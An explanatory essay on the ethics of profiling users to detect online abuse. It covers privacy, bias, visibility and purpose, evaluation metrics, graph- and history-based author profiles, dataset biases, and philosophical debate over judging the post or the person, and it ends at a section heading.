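# Ethical limits on profiling users to detect online abuse: privacy, bias, visibility and purpose

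## What it means to profile users for abuse, and the four ethical questions

Many social networks, forums, online games and marketplaces search what their users write to one another for abuse such as hate speech, harassment, grooming and fraud. A service can judge each post by its words and images alone. It profiles users when it also considers what it knows or guesses about the person who wrote the post, such as their gender, their earlier posts or the people they follow. Researchers and regulators have not settled when a service may profile users, which data it may use, or what it may do to people as a result.

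The meaning of a comment can depend on who wrote it. *Modeling Users and Online Communities for Abuse Detection* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2021) gives the example "Had an accident, women can't drive it seems!" A woman who has just scraped her own car may well be joking about herself, while a man who posts it under a story about someone else's crash is more likely to be sneering at women. A classifier (a program that sorts posts into categories such as abusive and harmless) that reads only the text has to give both the same label. Knowing the author's gender helps but does not settle the matter, since a woman can write the line about another woman and mean it. The service also needs a way to find out the author's gender.

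### Abuse, moderation and profiling

Abuse has no agreed definition. *Tackling Online Abuse* (Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova, 2019), a survey of automated detection methods, counts as abuse any expression "meant to denigrate or offend a particular person or group". *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) includes any language that "could offend, demean, or marginalize another person". The difference matters for profiling because facts about the author are more relevant if abuse depends on what the author meant than if it depends on how the words could affect a reader. Both definitions cover only language, but services also look for conduct that can't be detected from any single message, such as an adult gradually grooming a child. A broader definition of abuse therefore includes any expression or conduct that denigrates, threatens or exploits people.

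Researchers also separate explicit abuse, which contains slurs or threats, from implicit abuse, which works through sarcasm, stereotypes or ambiguous words, as in the line about women drivers. People find implicit abuse hard to label too. In the 2019 survey, Mishra and colleagues compare a cyberbullying dataset with a set of 16,907 tweets labelled for racism and sexism. Labellers agreed 93% of the time on the first, while 85% of the disagreements on the second were about sexism. Engineers train and test their classifiers on labels like these, so some of the apparent classifier errors come from disagreement among labellers.

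The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes these practices in detail in *Content moderation and data protection* (2024). It defines content moderation as the analysis of users' content to see whether it meets certain standards, plus any action the service takes as a result. The ICO was the country's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when a new body took over its functions, as the culture department announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

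Moderators can review a post without knowing who wrote it. The ICO's *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?* gives the example of a gaming forum that replaces names and account handles with reference numbers before a team scans uploads, because the team's job concerns only the content. The posts are still personal data in law, since the forum keeps the key that links each number to a user, but a poster's history cannot influence the team's judgement.

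Profiling is a different activity, and the ICO covers it in separate guidance, *Profiling tools for online safety* (2025). That guidance is now under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law about six weeks before the guidance came out. The legal definition comes from Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, of which the UK keeps its own version. It defines profiling as using someone's data, by automated means, to judge or predict something about them, such as their health, interests, reliability, behaviour or movements. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. The 2019 survey first uses "user profiling" to mean using people's features and identity traits to model how likely users with those traits are to be abusive, and only later extends it to what a neural network learns from their posts and contacts. The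 UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which obliges services to protect users from illegal content, distinguishes "user profiling technology" from "behaviour identification technology". In *About this guidance*, the ICO expects both to count as profiling under the GDPR, and adds that the Act does not specifically require services to profile in that sense.

A user profile is any description of a user that a computer derives from their data. It may be a short list of traits, a vector, or a single risk score. A vector is a row of numbers that a neural network computes from someone's comments or connections, and no human can read it directly. A risk score, which some services call a "reputation score", estimates how likely an account is to break the rules. Even a service that evaluates a user at login and deletes the result a second later has profiled them.

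### One account, four stages

The ICO's *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* divides the work of a profiling tool into input, analysis, output and application. In an invented example, Dana runs an amateur football team and joins a forum to find players. She registers with her email address, town and gender. In her first week she posts four times and sends private messages to forty strangers. Nine of them block her and most of the others never answer. Three accept her as a friend, and two of them have past bans for selling fake match tickets.

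All of this is possible *input*, and it falls into three kinds. Dana's gender and town are traits. She stated them, but a service can also infer traits that a user never gave, and Kiritchenko and colleagues point out that researchers building abuse classifiers have done this with gender and location. Her posts, her forty messages and the nine blocks are behavioural signals, which describe her own conduct. The ticket sellers' bans are data about her contacts and show nothing directly about what she did. The ICO instead sorts inputs by how the service came to hold them (content that users post, details they provide, activity the service observes). Sorting by what the data describe fits the ethical questions better, because people tend to think it fairer to answer for their own acts than for their gender or their friends. When the forum uses contact data to score Dana, it also processes her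 friends' records, and a tool that reads message text may process data about people who have never used the service.

At the *analysis* stage, the tool looks for patterns in those inputs. Some tools use rules that people wrote. The ICO gives the example of a rule that flags users who often message strangers and then get blocked or ignored, a possible sign of spam. Dana's account matches that rule. Other tools use machine learning. Suppose the forum's engineers trained a model on accounts that moderators had already banned. Many of those accounts had unanswered messages and banned friends. Dana's account does too, so the model rates it as similar to them, even though nobody wrote a rule linking those traits to abuse.

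The *output* is a score of 0.8 on a spam scale from 0 to 1. This prediction is also personal data in its own right, because it evaluates an identifiable person. In *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information in our profiling tools?*, the ICO advises services to mark such outputs in their records as "statistically informed guesses". This matters because a moderator who opens Dana's file six months later will treat her differently after finding "spammer" than after finding "0.8 on the spam model, unchecked".

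*Application* is the stage at which the score affects Dana. The forum stops any account that scores above 0.7 from messaging strangers for a month. Moderation actions in general range from a warning to a ban. A service can let the score decide alone, as this forum does, or combine it with a judgement of the content. Dana's messages ask whether people would like to play left back on Sundays, so a second check on the text would probably have spared her the restriction. If she had scored 0.6, the forum would still have kept the number, and perhaps a note of its decision not to act, and both could count against her next time.

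### Measuring how often a tool is right

Dana is a false positive: a harmless user whom the system marks as abusive. (The term covers harmless posts in the same way.) The opposite error is a false negative, an abusive user or post that the system misses. Two measures summarise these errors. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are abusive, and recall is the share of all abusive cases that the tool flags. Researchers often fold the two into one number, F1:

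F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This kind of average is close to the lower of the two figures. A tool with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, whereas an ordinary average would be 50%.

The table shows an invented service with 10,000 accounts, 100 of them abusive. The same tool runs at a low threshold, which flags accounts readily, and at a high one, which flags only the clearest cases.

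| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts flagged | 70 | 45 |
| Harmless accounts flagged (false positives) | 70 | 5 |
| Abusive accounts missed (false negatives) | 30 | 55 |
| Precision | 50% | 90% |
| Recall | 70% | 45% |
| F1 | 58% | 60% |

The F1 scores are almost equal, yet the service wrongly flags fourteen times as many people at the low threshold. F1 hides this difference because it weighs precision and recall equally, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. A wrong removal restricts someone's speech and can damage their reputation, as Kiritchenko and colleagues observe, while a missed case leaves a victim exposed. The ICO accordingly tells services to choose the balance between these errors by how severe the harm is and what will happen to the users the tool flags. A low threshold makes sense for a grooming detector that alerts a human reviewer,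 but it is much harder to defend for a system that bans people automatically.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless here. At the low threshold the tool is right about 9,900 accounts out of 10,000, or 99%, and a tool that never flags anyone would have the same accuracy.

Precision also depends on how common abuse is in the data. At the low threshold, the tool wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless accounts (its false positive rate). If 3,200 of 10,000 accounts in a test set are abusive, the same tool will correctly flag 2,240 of them and wrongly flag about 48 harmless ones, for a precision of 98% instead of 50%. Many research datasets are closer to this second mixture because researchers often collect posts by searching for abusive words. Nearly a third of the 16,907 tweets mentioned above are labelled racist or sexist, while only 0.87% of a sample of 4,802 posts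 from the gaming site Kongregate were harassment. A high F1 on the tweets therefore does not mean that the system will wrongly flag few innocent users on a live service. Some studies instead report the AUC, the chance that a system scores a random abusive post higher than a random harmless one, which is 50% for random guessing.

### The four questions

By 2019 researchers had begun to use user profiles in their classifiers, and Mishra and colleagues noted that nobody had yet discussed ethical guidelines for doing so. Their survey sets out four considerations in one paragraph near the end.

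The first question is about privacy. They ask whether the profile rests on identity traits such as gender and race "or solely on their online behavior", and whether the method generalises properly from identifiable people to trends in a population. Behaviour may not be the safer basis that their wording suggests, because Dana's record of messages and blocks reveals more about her week than her gender does, and data protection law covers both.

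The question about bias is whether training is likely to bias the system against users with certain traits. A model trained on past bans will reproduce the tendencies of whoever issued them. The ICO, a regulator, describes the same concern in terms of results in *How do we use profiling tools fairly and transparently?*, which says profiling is less likely to be fair if a tool keeps misjudging people or leads to unjust discrimination.

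The survey's question about visibility is whether users can observe, directly or indirectly, "how they (or others) have been profiled". Dana would want to know that her messages were blocked because of a score. She would not want the rest of the forum to know, because anyone who noticed that the system rates her as likely to be abusive could report her harmless posts and expect the reports to be upheld. This is a risk of observability, and measures that give users more visibility can make it worse.

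The last question is about purpose, and asks whether the service profiles people to act against them or for something "more benign", such as understanding what they write. The two are not always easy to separate. For example, a system that uses Dana's profile only to interpret her post still acts against her if it then deletes the post.

Mishra and colleagues did not answer these questions. They wrote that they hoped to start a debate, and two years later they took one of its three main positions themselves. The first is that a service should consider who wrote a post when judging it, because the same words can be abuse from one person and a joke from another. The second is that a service should judge only the post, so that nobody's words count for more or less because of who they are. The third is that services should profile accounts directly, under safeguards, because some abuse does not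 show in the content of any post or is in content the service cannot examine.

Each approach treats Dana's forty messages differently. A system that checks only the text allows them, since an invitation to play football breaks no rule. A system that interprets the text using her account might classify her as a team organiser or a spammer, depending on which parts of the account it uses. A system that scores the account directly blocks her, along with the ticket seller whose messages are just as polite.

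## The case for reading a post in light of who wrote it

In their 2021 position paper, Mishra and colleagues argue that a service often needs to know something about an author before it can tell whether a comment is abusive. That knowledge adds little when the comment is an open threat, but it matters much more when the abuse is implicit, as it can be in the line about women drivers.

### What the words leave out

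The paper describes four kinds of context that information about a post's author can supply. One is community norms, since whether the n-word is abusive depends heavily on the ethnicity of the writer and of the people they are addressing. Another is vocabulary. Groups sometimes turn an ordinary word into a slur, and a service can work out the new meaning sooner by looking at how the author's contacts use the word.

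After the Rochdale scandal, in which British courts convicted several British-Asian men of grooming children, many Twitter accounts openly expressed hatred of Muslims. People who share a stereotype about a group can also allude to it sarcastically without stating it, and a service that knows what a community has been discussing is more likely to catch the allusion.

The remaining kind of context is demographic. Mishra and colleagues cite a study that mapped hateful tweets across the United States and found more slurs against minorities in less diverse areas, and another that found coarser language in male-only discussion groups than in female-only ones. This is a weaker argument than the one from how a community uses a word, which helps establish what the word means there. A higher rate of slurs in a region only changes the odds that a particular resident posted one, and it counts against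 residents who never have.

Reclaimed slurs are probably the clearest case for looking at the author. These are insults that members of the insulted group, LGBTQ+ people in particular, now use to express pride or solidarity. According to *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), which describes a system for recognising reclaimed slurs, algorithms that miss this context often flag harmless posts as toxic or let real hate speech through. The same sentence can be an insult or a reclaimed use, so a classifier can't always distinguish the two from the text alone.

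### Intent and the platforms' own rules

Platform rules often depend on what a user meant. Instagram, for example, may let people share hate speech to challenge it if they make that intention clear (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025, *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*). A classifier given only the words cannot reliably apply such a rule. ToxicBERT, a program that labels sentences as hateful or toxic, flags a joking threat to kill someone if they leave the dishes again as if it were real.

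Wang and colleagues then checked how far researchers had addressed this problem. Of 42 papers that introduced datasets of abuse, 20 mentioned intent in their instructions to labellers, and 15 gave the labellers some context, such as the rest of the conversation. Only three did both and also asked who the target was. Of 168 papers on detection methods, 16 used data about the user's account. Most classifiers therefore learn from labels that people gave to isolated sentences, and are unlikely to detect an intention that the labellers couldn't see.

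They propose giving labellers and classifiers more context, including the user's history. A system could search the author's earlier posts for the ones most relevant to the post it is judging. They also suggest a method that needs no profile, in which a platform asks users to state their purpose when they share certain kinds of content and keeps the answer as evidence.

They acknowledge that more context raises privacy concerns, and that labellers may interpret it in different ways and agree less often. They also don't claim that intent is the only reasonable standard, since some approaches judge content by the harm it does. A profile is also only indirect evidence of intent, because it can show that somebody has often posted sexist jokes but not what they meant by a particular post.

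Mishra and colleagues also hope that profiles will help a service explain its verdicts. They think a good explanation gives evidence of intent, points to the abusive phrases, identifies the target and states the stereotype behind the comment. They give the example "You're a pig!", which may be a slur if the target belongs to certain religions and otherwise a remark about cleanliness. But this difference depends on who the target is, and they acknowledge that the methods they review do not model the target.

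### How engineers build a profile

In most of the experiments, engineers represent each comment and its author as two vectors, join them, and train a classifier on comments that people have labelled. They compare it with a baseline classifier that uses the text alone. One simple way to turn text into numbers is to count character n-grams, meaning every run of one to four characters. These counts still work when somebody misspells a slur, because many of the runs stay the same.

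Many of the experiments also use the same data, the 16,907 tweets labeled for racism and sexism mentioned earlier. Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published the set in 2016 as a list of tweet IDs and labels, so other researchers have to download the tweets themselves. Users delete tweets and Twitter suspends accounts, so later studies have had fewer tweets.

In the oldest approach, an engineer chooses facts about the user, such as age, gender or number of followers, and writes them down as numbers. Waseem and Hovy guessed Twitter users' gender from their names, but adding gender to the n-gram counts only raised F1 from 73.89% to 73.93%. Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018), in *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, found no correlation between hateful text and the characteristics of the people who posted it. Some user features still slightly improved their classifier on data in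 three languages, and those describing the user's network helped most consistently. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, gender together with follower counts and activity added about 3 points.

Other engineers let a neural network learn a vector for each user from past comments. John Pavlopoulos and colleagues did this in 2017 with about 1.6 million comments that moderators of the Greek news site Gazzetta had accepted or rejected. Each user's vector starts as random numbers. Each time one of the user's comments comes up in training, the program adjusts the vector slightly to move the network's prediction closer to the moderator's decision. The researchers also sorted users into four types. Users with more than ten comments were "red" if moderators had rejected at least two thirds of them, "yellow" for a third to two thirds, and "green" for less. Everyone else was "unknown". The AUC rose from 79.24%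 to 80.71%. A type like "red" summarizes past verdicts, so it can help predict whether a new comment will break the rules, but it gives no clue to what the comment means.

In 2018, Jing Qian and colleagues built a network that condensed a user's recent tweets into one vector and added another from similar tweets by other people. F1 rose from 70.3% to 77.4% on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, with racism and sexism merged into one class.

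The largest gains came from the social graph. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, linked any two authors in Waseem and Hovy's set if one followed the other, which gave 7,561 links between 1,836 people. They then used a method called node2vec. It starts at one author, moves along the links from account to account and records which accounts it reaches, and it repeats this many times for every author. Each author gets a vector of 200 numbers, and the program adjusts these until an author's vector predicts as well as possible which accounts turn up nearby. In symbols, it looks for the vectors that maximise

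Σ log P(N(v) | v)

where the sum runs over every author v, and N(v) is the set of accounts that the method reached from v. Two people who move in the same circles end up with similar vectors even if neither follows the other. Dana's vector would be close to the ticket sellers' if she and they shared many contacts. Nothing that anyone wrote goes into the calculation. Roughly 400 authors had no links to anyone else in the dataset, so they all received the same vector of zeros.

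The position paper reports that F1 on sexist tweets rose from 72.09% to 82.75%, but those two figures come from different systems. The n-gram classifier went from 72.09% to 82.47% and a neural network from 72.24% to 82.75%, so each gained about ten points. On racist tweets, the n-gram classifier gained less than three. Mishra and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the close connections among many of the 527 users who posted sexist tweets. Sociologists call people's tendency to form ties with others like themselves homophily.

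A follower graph carries no information about whether anybody posts abuse. To add it, Mishra, Del Tredici and colleagues (2019), in *Abusive Language Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks*, put each of 16,202 tweets into the graph as a point of its own and linked it to its author. Every point starts with a row that records which words it contains, and an author's row covers all of their tweets. A graph convolutional network then updates the rows in layers:

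new rows = σ(Ã × old rows × W)

Multiplying by Ã, which represents the links, turns each row into a weighted mix of itself and its neighbours' rows. The link between points i and j has the weight 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where d is a point's number of links, counting one to itself, so an account with hundreds of contacts does not dominate the others. W is a grid of numbers, and σ is a simple non-linear function. With two layers, information can travel two steps, for example from a tweet to its author and on to that author's follower. During training, the network adjusts W until it gives the right label to as many of the training tweets as possible. The engineers then use each author's row from the first layer as that author's profile.

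With these profiles, F1 on sexist tweets reached 84.44%, against 82.61% with the follower graph alone and 71.38% with text alone. One error they corrected involved a tweet asking who was going to win the people's choice, with the hashtag of an Australian cooking show. The classifier with follower profiles had labelled the tweet sexist because people around the author posted sexist tweets, which a system that ignored the author would not have taken into account.

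| Profile added to the text | Data | Measure | Text alone | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | F1 | 73.89% | 73.93% |
| Vector per user, from moderators' verdicts | Greek news comments | AUC | 79.24% | 80.71% |
| Vector from the words of recent tweets | Waseem and Hovy's tweets, racism and sexism merged | F1 | 70.3% | 77.4% |
| Follower graph (node2vec) | Waseem and Hovy's tweets, sexism only | F1 | 72.24% | 82.75% |
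| Follower graph with tweets (graph convolutional network) | Waseem and Hovy's tweets, sexism only | F1 | 71.38% | 84.44% |

A 2019 study listed in the position paper also gained 5 points of F1, on a different dataset, by linking Twitter users who had retweeted one another. On a French gaming site, a classifier that used only the graph of who talked to whom around a comment's author scored 89%, against 81% for one that used the content. *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018) used the network to identify hateful accounts instead of hateful posts, and reached an AUC of 95%, against 88% for methods based on content.

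### Two ways a dataset can flatter a profile

Mishra and colleagues warn in the position paper that these gains can be misleading when a small number of people wrote most of the comments, a problem called comment-distribution bias. A classifier can then score well by recognising those people. A profile makes this easy, since a vector that belongs to one user identifies that user.

Label-distribution bias arises when researchers collect only a user's abusive comments. Suppose Sam has posted 500 harmless comments and 5 abusive ones, and the dataset contains only the 5. Every comment with Sam's vector is then abusive, so the classifier learns to label everything Sam writes as abuse. On the live service, it would mislabel about 99% of Sam's comments. This bias also makes homophily look more powerful than it is, because if the dataset contains only the abusive comments of Sam's friends, the whole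 group appears to post only abuse.

The first problem is severe in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that one person had written 44% of the sexist tweets and another 96% of the racist ones. Together, the two wrote 65% of the tweets labelled hateful. Arango and colleagues calculate that a program that only recognised these two accounts would score an F1 of 87%.

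Arango and colleagues then re-tested two leading classifiers whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Neither used profiles. One team had let its program learn from the test tweets while building its word vectors. The other had duplicated hateful tweets before dividing the data, so copies of one tweet could end up in both the training set and the test set. Fixing these errors lowered the average F1 across the classes to 73.1% and 79.6%. The researchers next made sure that no author appeared in both sets and merged racism and sexism into one class, and the averages dropped to 43.9% and 34.9%. On the hateful tweets alone, F1 was 23.5% for one classifier and 6.7% for the other.

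So the classifiers had learned to recognise authors from text alone, probably through their favourite subjects and phrases. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, notes that "football" and "announcer" are among the words most strongly associated with hate in this dataset. Some of the drop may have a different cause, though. When one person has written nearly all the racist tweets, separating the authors in the training and test data also means testing on racist tweets quite unlike those in training.

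To repair the data, Arango and colleagues limited each user to 250 tweets per class and added the hateful tweets from a collection that Thomas Davidson and colleagues had published in 2017. With each user's tweets still confined to either the training set or the test set, average F1 recovered to 78.4% and 75.8%. On a third dataset, which was not used for training, F1 on hateful tweets rose from about 21% to 52.8% and 62.3%, even though the repaired training set was only half as large. But the repair introduced what Mishra and colleagues define as label-distribution bias, because the users added from Davidson's collection appear in the merged set only with hateful tweets.

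This kind of check requires knowing which tweets share an author. Arango and colleagues asked the organisers of the third dataset for that information, but the organisers refused, citing the GDPR and arguing that hate speech detection should concern language and not users.

### Do profiles help with unfamiliar authors?

The graph experiments split their data by tweet, so the same people appeared in both training and testing. Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, ran a fairer comparison for profiles built from past posts. They averaged the word vectors of each author's latest 20 tweets and gave the classifier this average along with the tweet to be judged. They measured the gain from the profile with the data split by tweet, and again with each author's tweets kept entirely in either training or testing. The table shows F1 on the abusive class.

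| Data and class | Split by tweet: text alone | Split by tweet: with history | Split by author: text alone | Split by author: with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 70.7% | 81.9% | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| Davidson, hate | 33.6% | 34.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% |
| Merged set from Arango and colleagues, hate | 76.4% | 79.8% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

The gain on sexist tweets shrinks from eleven points to three when the authors are new, and on Davidson's data it becomes a small loss. Only 6 of the racist tweets were still online, too few to test the gain on racism.

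Chaudhry and Lease call their results encouraging but admit to confounding factors. Many users in the Davidson dataset had almost no history to download, which would hide a real benefit from using it. The results could also overstate the benefit, because a user's latest 20 tweets could include some written after the tweet being classified, which a service would never have at the time.

They also show a case where history helps. One author tweeted that women's pay is lower because of supply and demand, which by itself might pass for a clumsy remark about economics, but the same person had earlier used the hashtag "#FeminismIsAwful". With the author's history, the classifier labelled the tweet sexist, as the human labellers had, and its accuracy on this author rose from 53% to 87%.

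Splitting by author measures what a profile adds for a person whose posts nobody has labelled yet, so it is more than a stricter version of splitting by tweet. A large service has already judged many posts by its regular users, so some of the gain from the tests split by tweet would be real there, but it would come from predicting who will offend again. The position paper's main argument is about understanding what a comment means, and the relevant evidence is the three-point gain on sexism, the one-point gain on the merged set and the small loss on Davidson's data.

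A profile based on past posts also has to account for people changing. Chaudhry and Lease suggest giving older tweets less weight, or ignoring them after a while. They add that platforms have more trouble with suspended users who open new accounts with no history.

More recent text classifiers still pick up information about authors, even when they aren't given profiles. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*, trained BERT, a language model that many classifiers build on, to detect hate speech in tweets and Reddit comments. They then tried to work out who had written each text from the numbers inside the trained model. For the ten most prolific authors in Waseem and Hovy's set, they were right 88% of the time, but three people wrote nearly all of these tweets, and always naming the most prolific one would be right 53% of the time. BERT already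 gave 84% before any training on hate speech, and on Reddit the training slightly lowered the score. Most of the information about authorship therefore comes from how people write and what they write about. It still affected results, because the Twitter classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets by some authors far more often than by others.

### Large language models and other kinds of context

All the profile experiments in the first table predate today's large language models, which can read a post together with pages of background. Recent research has used this ability mainly to add context other than information about the author. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) finds that implicit hate remains far harder to detect than explicit hate, and tests whether a language model can help by writing background information about a post.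 *Context Matters* (2025) reports that features of the surrounding conversation can greatly improve detection compared with using the post alone.

Missing conversation may explain part of why profiles helped in the older experiments. Waseem and Hovy's labellers took the wider discussion into account, so they marked as sexist a tweet that reads only "Just 'her body' right?" The published dataset leaves that discussion out, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that their follower profiles worked partly as a substitute for it. If so, a service that still has the whole thread could get some of the same benefit by giving it to the classifier.

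Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, several sentences with and without a description of the situation, and found that the description affected its verdicts. They tested only a handful of examples and did not measure accuracy.

The most direct recent test of author information concerns reclaimed slurs. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams tried to recognise them in Italian, Spanish and English posts. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), who took part, explain that systems had to decide whether the writer used a potentially offensive term with a reclaimed intent, given only the message in one task and also the author's biography, where there was one, in the other. Teams submitted 61 sets of predictions for the message-only task and 27 for the task with biographies.

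A biography is a modest profile that users write themselves. It can settle how to interpret a slur when it mentions that the author is gay or trans, but many biographies don't. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from the post and the biography whether the author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, and uses the estimate to interpret the slur. A service that did this would protect some gay users from wrongful removals by guessing the sexual orientation of everyone who uses the word. The guess may also be less useful in other languages and cultures, since *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* points out that people reclaim slurs differently across them.

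There is good reason to think that context helps current models, but much less evidence that the context has to be a profile of the author. Reclaimed slurs are the most plausible exception, because their meaning can depend on whether the writer belongs to the group the slur targets, and the surrounding conversation may not reveal that.

### The authors' five conditions

Mishra and colleagues did not defend profiling without limits. Their position paper sets five conditions for research that uses information about users or communities:

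- Methods should not rely on personal traits such as gender or race, which can lead a system to label everything from one group abusive or harmless.
- Designers should check datasets for demographic bias, such as too narrow a range of dialects, as well as for comment-distribution and label-distribution bias.
- Designers should consider whether other people can observe how the system has profiled someone, and use that knowledge against them.
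- Researchers should ask whether to publish profiles or trained models at all, since these may identify users and expose their beliefs.
- Developers should state the purpose of a profile at the outset, and should prefer classifying comments to classifying users.

The condition on personal traits does not fit well with the paper's examples. How to read the joke about women drivers depends on the author's gender, and how to read the n-word example depends on ethnicity. Mishra and colleagues prefer profiles from the social graph, which they consider a safer way to generalise from individuals. They support this with the experiment in which a richer graph corrected errors like the one about the cooking show. But the users in the test set were also in the training set, so the experiment can't show how well graph profiles generalise to other users.

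## The case for judging the post and not the person

On this view, a moderation system should decide only whether a post breaks the rules. The same sentence gets the same verdict whether its author is new, has posted politely for years or has a long record of violations. The dataset organisers who would not tell Arango and colleagues which tweets shared an author took this position, arguing that hate speech detection should concern language and not users.

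The moral argument for judging the post and not the person is that people should answer for what they do, not for what similar people do. The privacy argument is that a detector should not learn who is speaking, because it could then expose anonymous users or judge people by their style.

### Answering for what one does

In the spring of 1965, managers at Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told employees not to serve troublemakers, which employees took to mean anyone who looked gay. The Janus Society, an early gay rights group, protested with leaflets. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, interprets the leaflet as asking Dewey's to turn people away only if their own behaviour warranted it. She argues that the complaint would stand even if young gay customers had been rowdier on average. Judging only the post applies the same standard to online speech.

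Philosophers call what Dewey's did statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to a generalisation about a group they belong to. It can happen without hostility. *Differences That Make a Difference* describes an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children and who asks an employer not to judge her by her group. The chapter extends her complaint to profiling by computer.

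Philosophers disagree about what it takes to treat someone as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that it means taking into account all the relevant information reasonably available, including statistics. Benjamin Eidelson thinks this reduces a particular kind of disrespect to a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), he bases the duty to treat people as individuals on autonomy, the capacity to shape one's own life. Anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to available, relevant evidence of how that person has used their autonomy, and must not disparage the person's ability to choose differently in future. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson compares ignoring someone's choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the raw materials.

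Neither definition requires a service to ignore the author. Under Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, a service that has a user's history and refuses to consult it may be failing to treat that user as an individual. Eidelson writes that respect for autonomy "never requires excluding true and relevant facts from consideration". The case for judging only the post therefore needs an argument beyond treating people as individuals.

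Oddly, Lippert-Rasmussen's definition also makes it easier for a service to meet the standard when it has less information about its users. Beeghly imagines a man raised in a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and thinks of them as degenerates. The more sheltered his life has been, the less relevant information he could reasonably have had, and the more easily he counts as treating them as individuals. Similarly, a forum that kept no records and deleted every post containing a slur would easily meet the standard, even when it deleted a gay user's affectionate joke.

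### Schauer's reply

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer doubts that judging people by generalisations is wrong in itself. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he points out that insurers set drivers' premiums this way and that most people accept it as a fact of life.

Schauer's draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) starts from a real lawsuit. In 1941 a bus forced Betty Smith off the road in Massachusetts at about one in the morning. She could not identify it, but she showed that only one company was licensed to run buses on that route. The courts accepted that the odds somewhat favoured her but rejected her claim because they wanted "direct" evidence. He replies that if she had claimed to glimpse the company's name through fog, without her glasses, a jury would almost certainly have heard the case, although such testimony would have been less reliable than the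 licence.

He then argues that direct evidence depends on generalisations too. A blind passenger who recognises a bus by its engine relies on the fact that most such sounds have come from buses. Liu and Liang (2020) describe a similar argument about words. Hearing one person call another "sweetie" suggests that they are a couple, but only because the people who talk that way are usually couples.

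Judging the post still involves judging by category. A text classifier labels a phrase as a threat because most similar phrases in its training data were threats. The author of an unusual joke can therefore be penalized for how other people have used the same words.

Schauer also uses a puzzle from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a town where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that a blue taxi caused an accident. Out of 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 blue taxis and mistake 17 green ones for blue, so a taxi reported as blue is more likely to be green. A classifier that reads a post is like the witness, and the author's usual conduct is like the mix of taxis in the town. If someone has almost never posted abuse, a flag on one of their posts is more likely to be a false positive. A system that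 ignores history cannot use this information to protect well-behaved users.

### Two profiles, one comment

The objection does not apply equally to every profile. Suppose someone posts "You need to be taught a lesson", and a text classifier puts the chance that it is abusive at 50%. The service removes anything above 75%. It could update its estimate with a profile, using Bayes' theorem:

odds after = odds before × P(profile | abusive) ÷ P(profile | harmless)

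A service could profile a comment's author by group or by past conduct. In the first case, it guesses that the author is a young man, and in its data young men wrote 60% of abusive comments and 15% of harmless ones. In the second, moderators have removed some of the author's earlier comments for threats, and users with such a record wrote 20% of abusive comments and 5% of harmless ones. Either profile multiplies the odds that the comment is abusive by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. The estimated probability of abuse rises to 80%, and the service removes the comment.

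If only accuracy matters, the two profiles are equally good. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition doesn't distinguish between them either, since it permits both as long as the service also considers all its other information about the user. It rules out relying only on age and gender when the service also has five years of the user's courteous comments.

Eidelson's account distinguishes judging users by their record from judging them by their group. Removed threats are evidence of choices the user made, while being a young man is not. A group profile also penalizes harmless users for abuse by strangers, and nothing they do will change it, whereas a user with a bad record can improve it.

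The record can still be unfair. Eidelson gives the example of an employer who rejects a job applicant over a criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups* quotes David Wasserman, who objects to reasoning that ignores a person's capacity to diverge "from his associates or from his past". A service that respected this capacity would give old violations less weight and count good conduct in the user's favour. It would also have to allow for errors, because a record lists moderators' verdicts, which can be wrong. It would be unfair, for example, for Dana's forum to count her messaging ban as a violation, because the ban was the forum's own mistake.

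Profiles based on contacts fall somewhere between the two. Munch and Knudsen distinguish social categories, such as gender, from groups that can act together because their members share intentions. They think ignoring someone's membership can be a mistake when that person acts as part of such a group. Someone who joins a chat to flood a stranger's page with insults has chosen to take part, so their membership is evidence of what they are doing. Dana accepted two friend requests from ticket sellers, which is much weaker evidence of a shared plan.

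### This kind of act, or this act?

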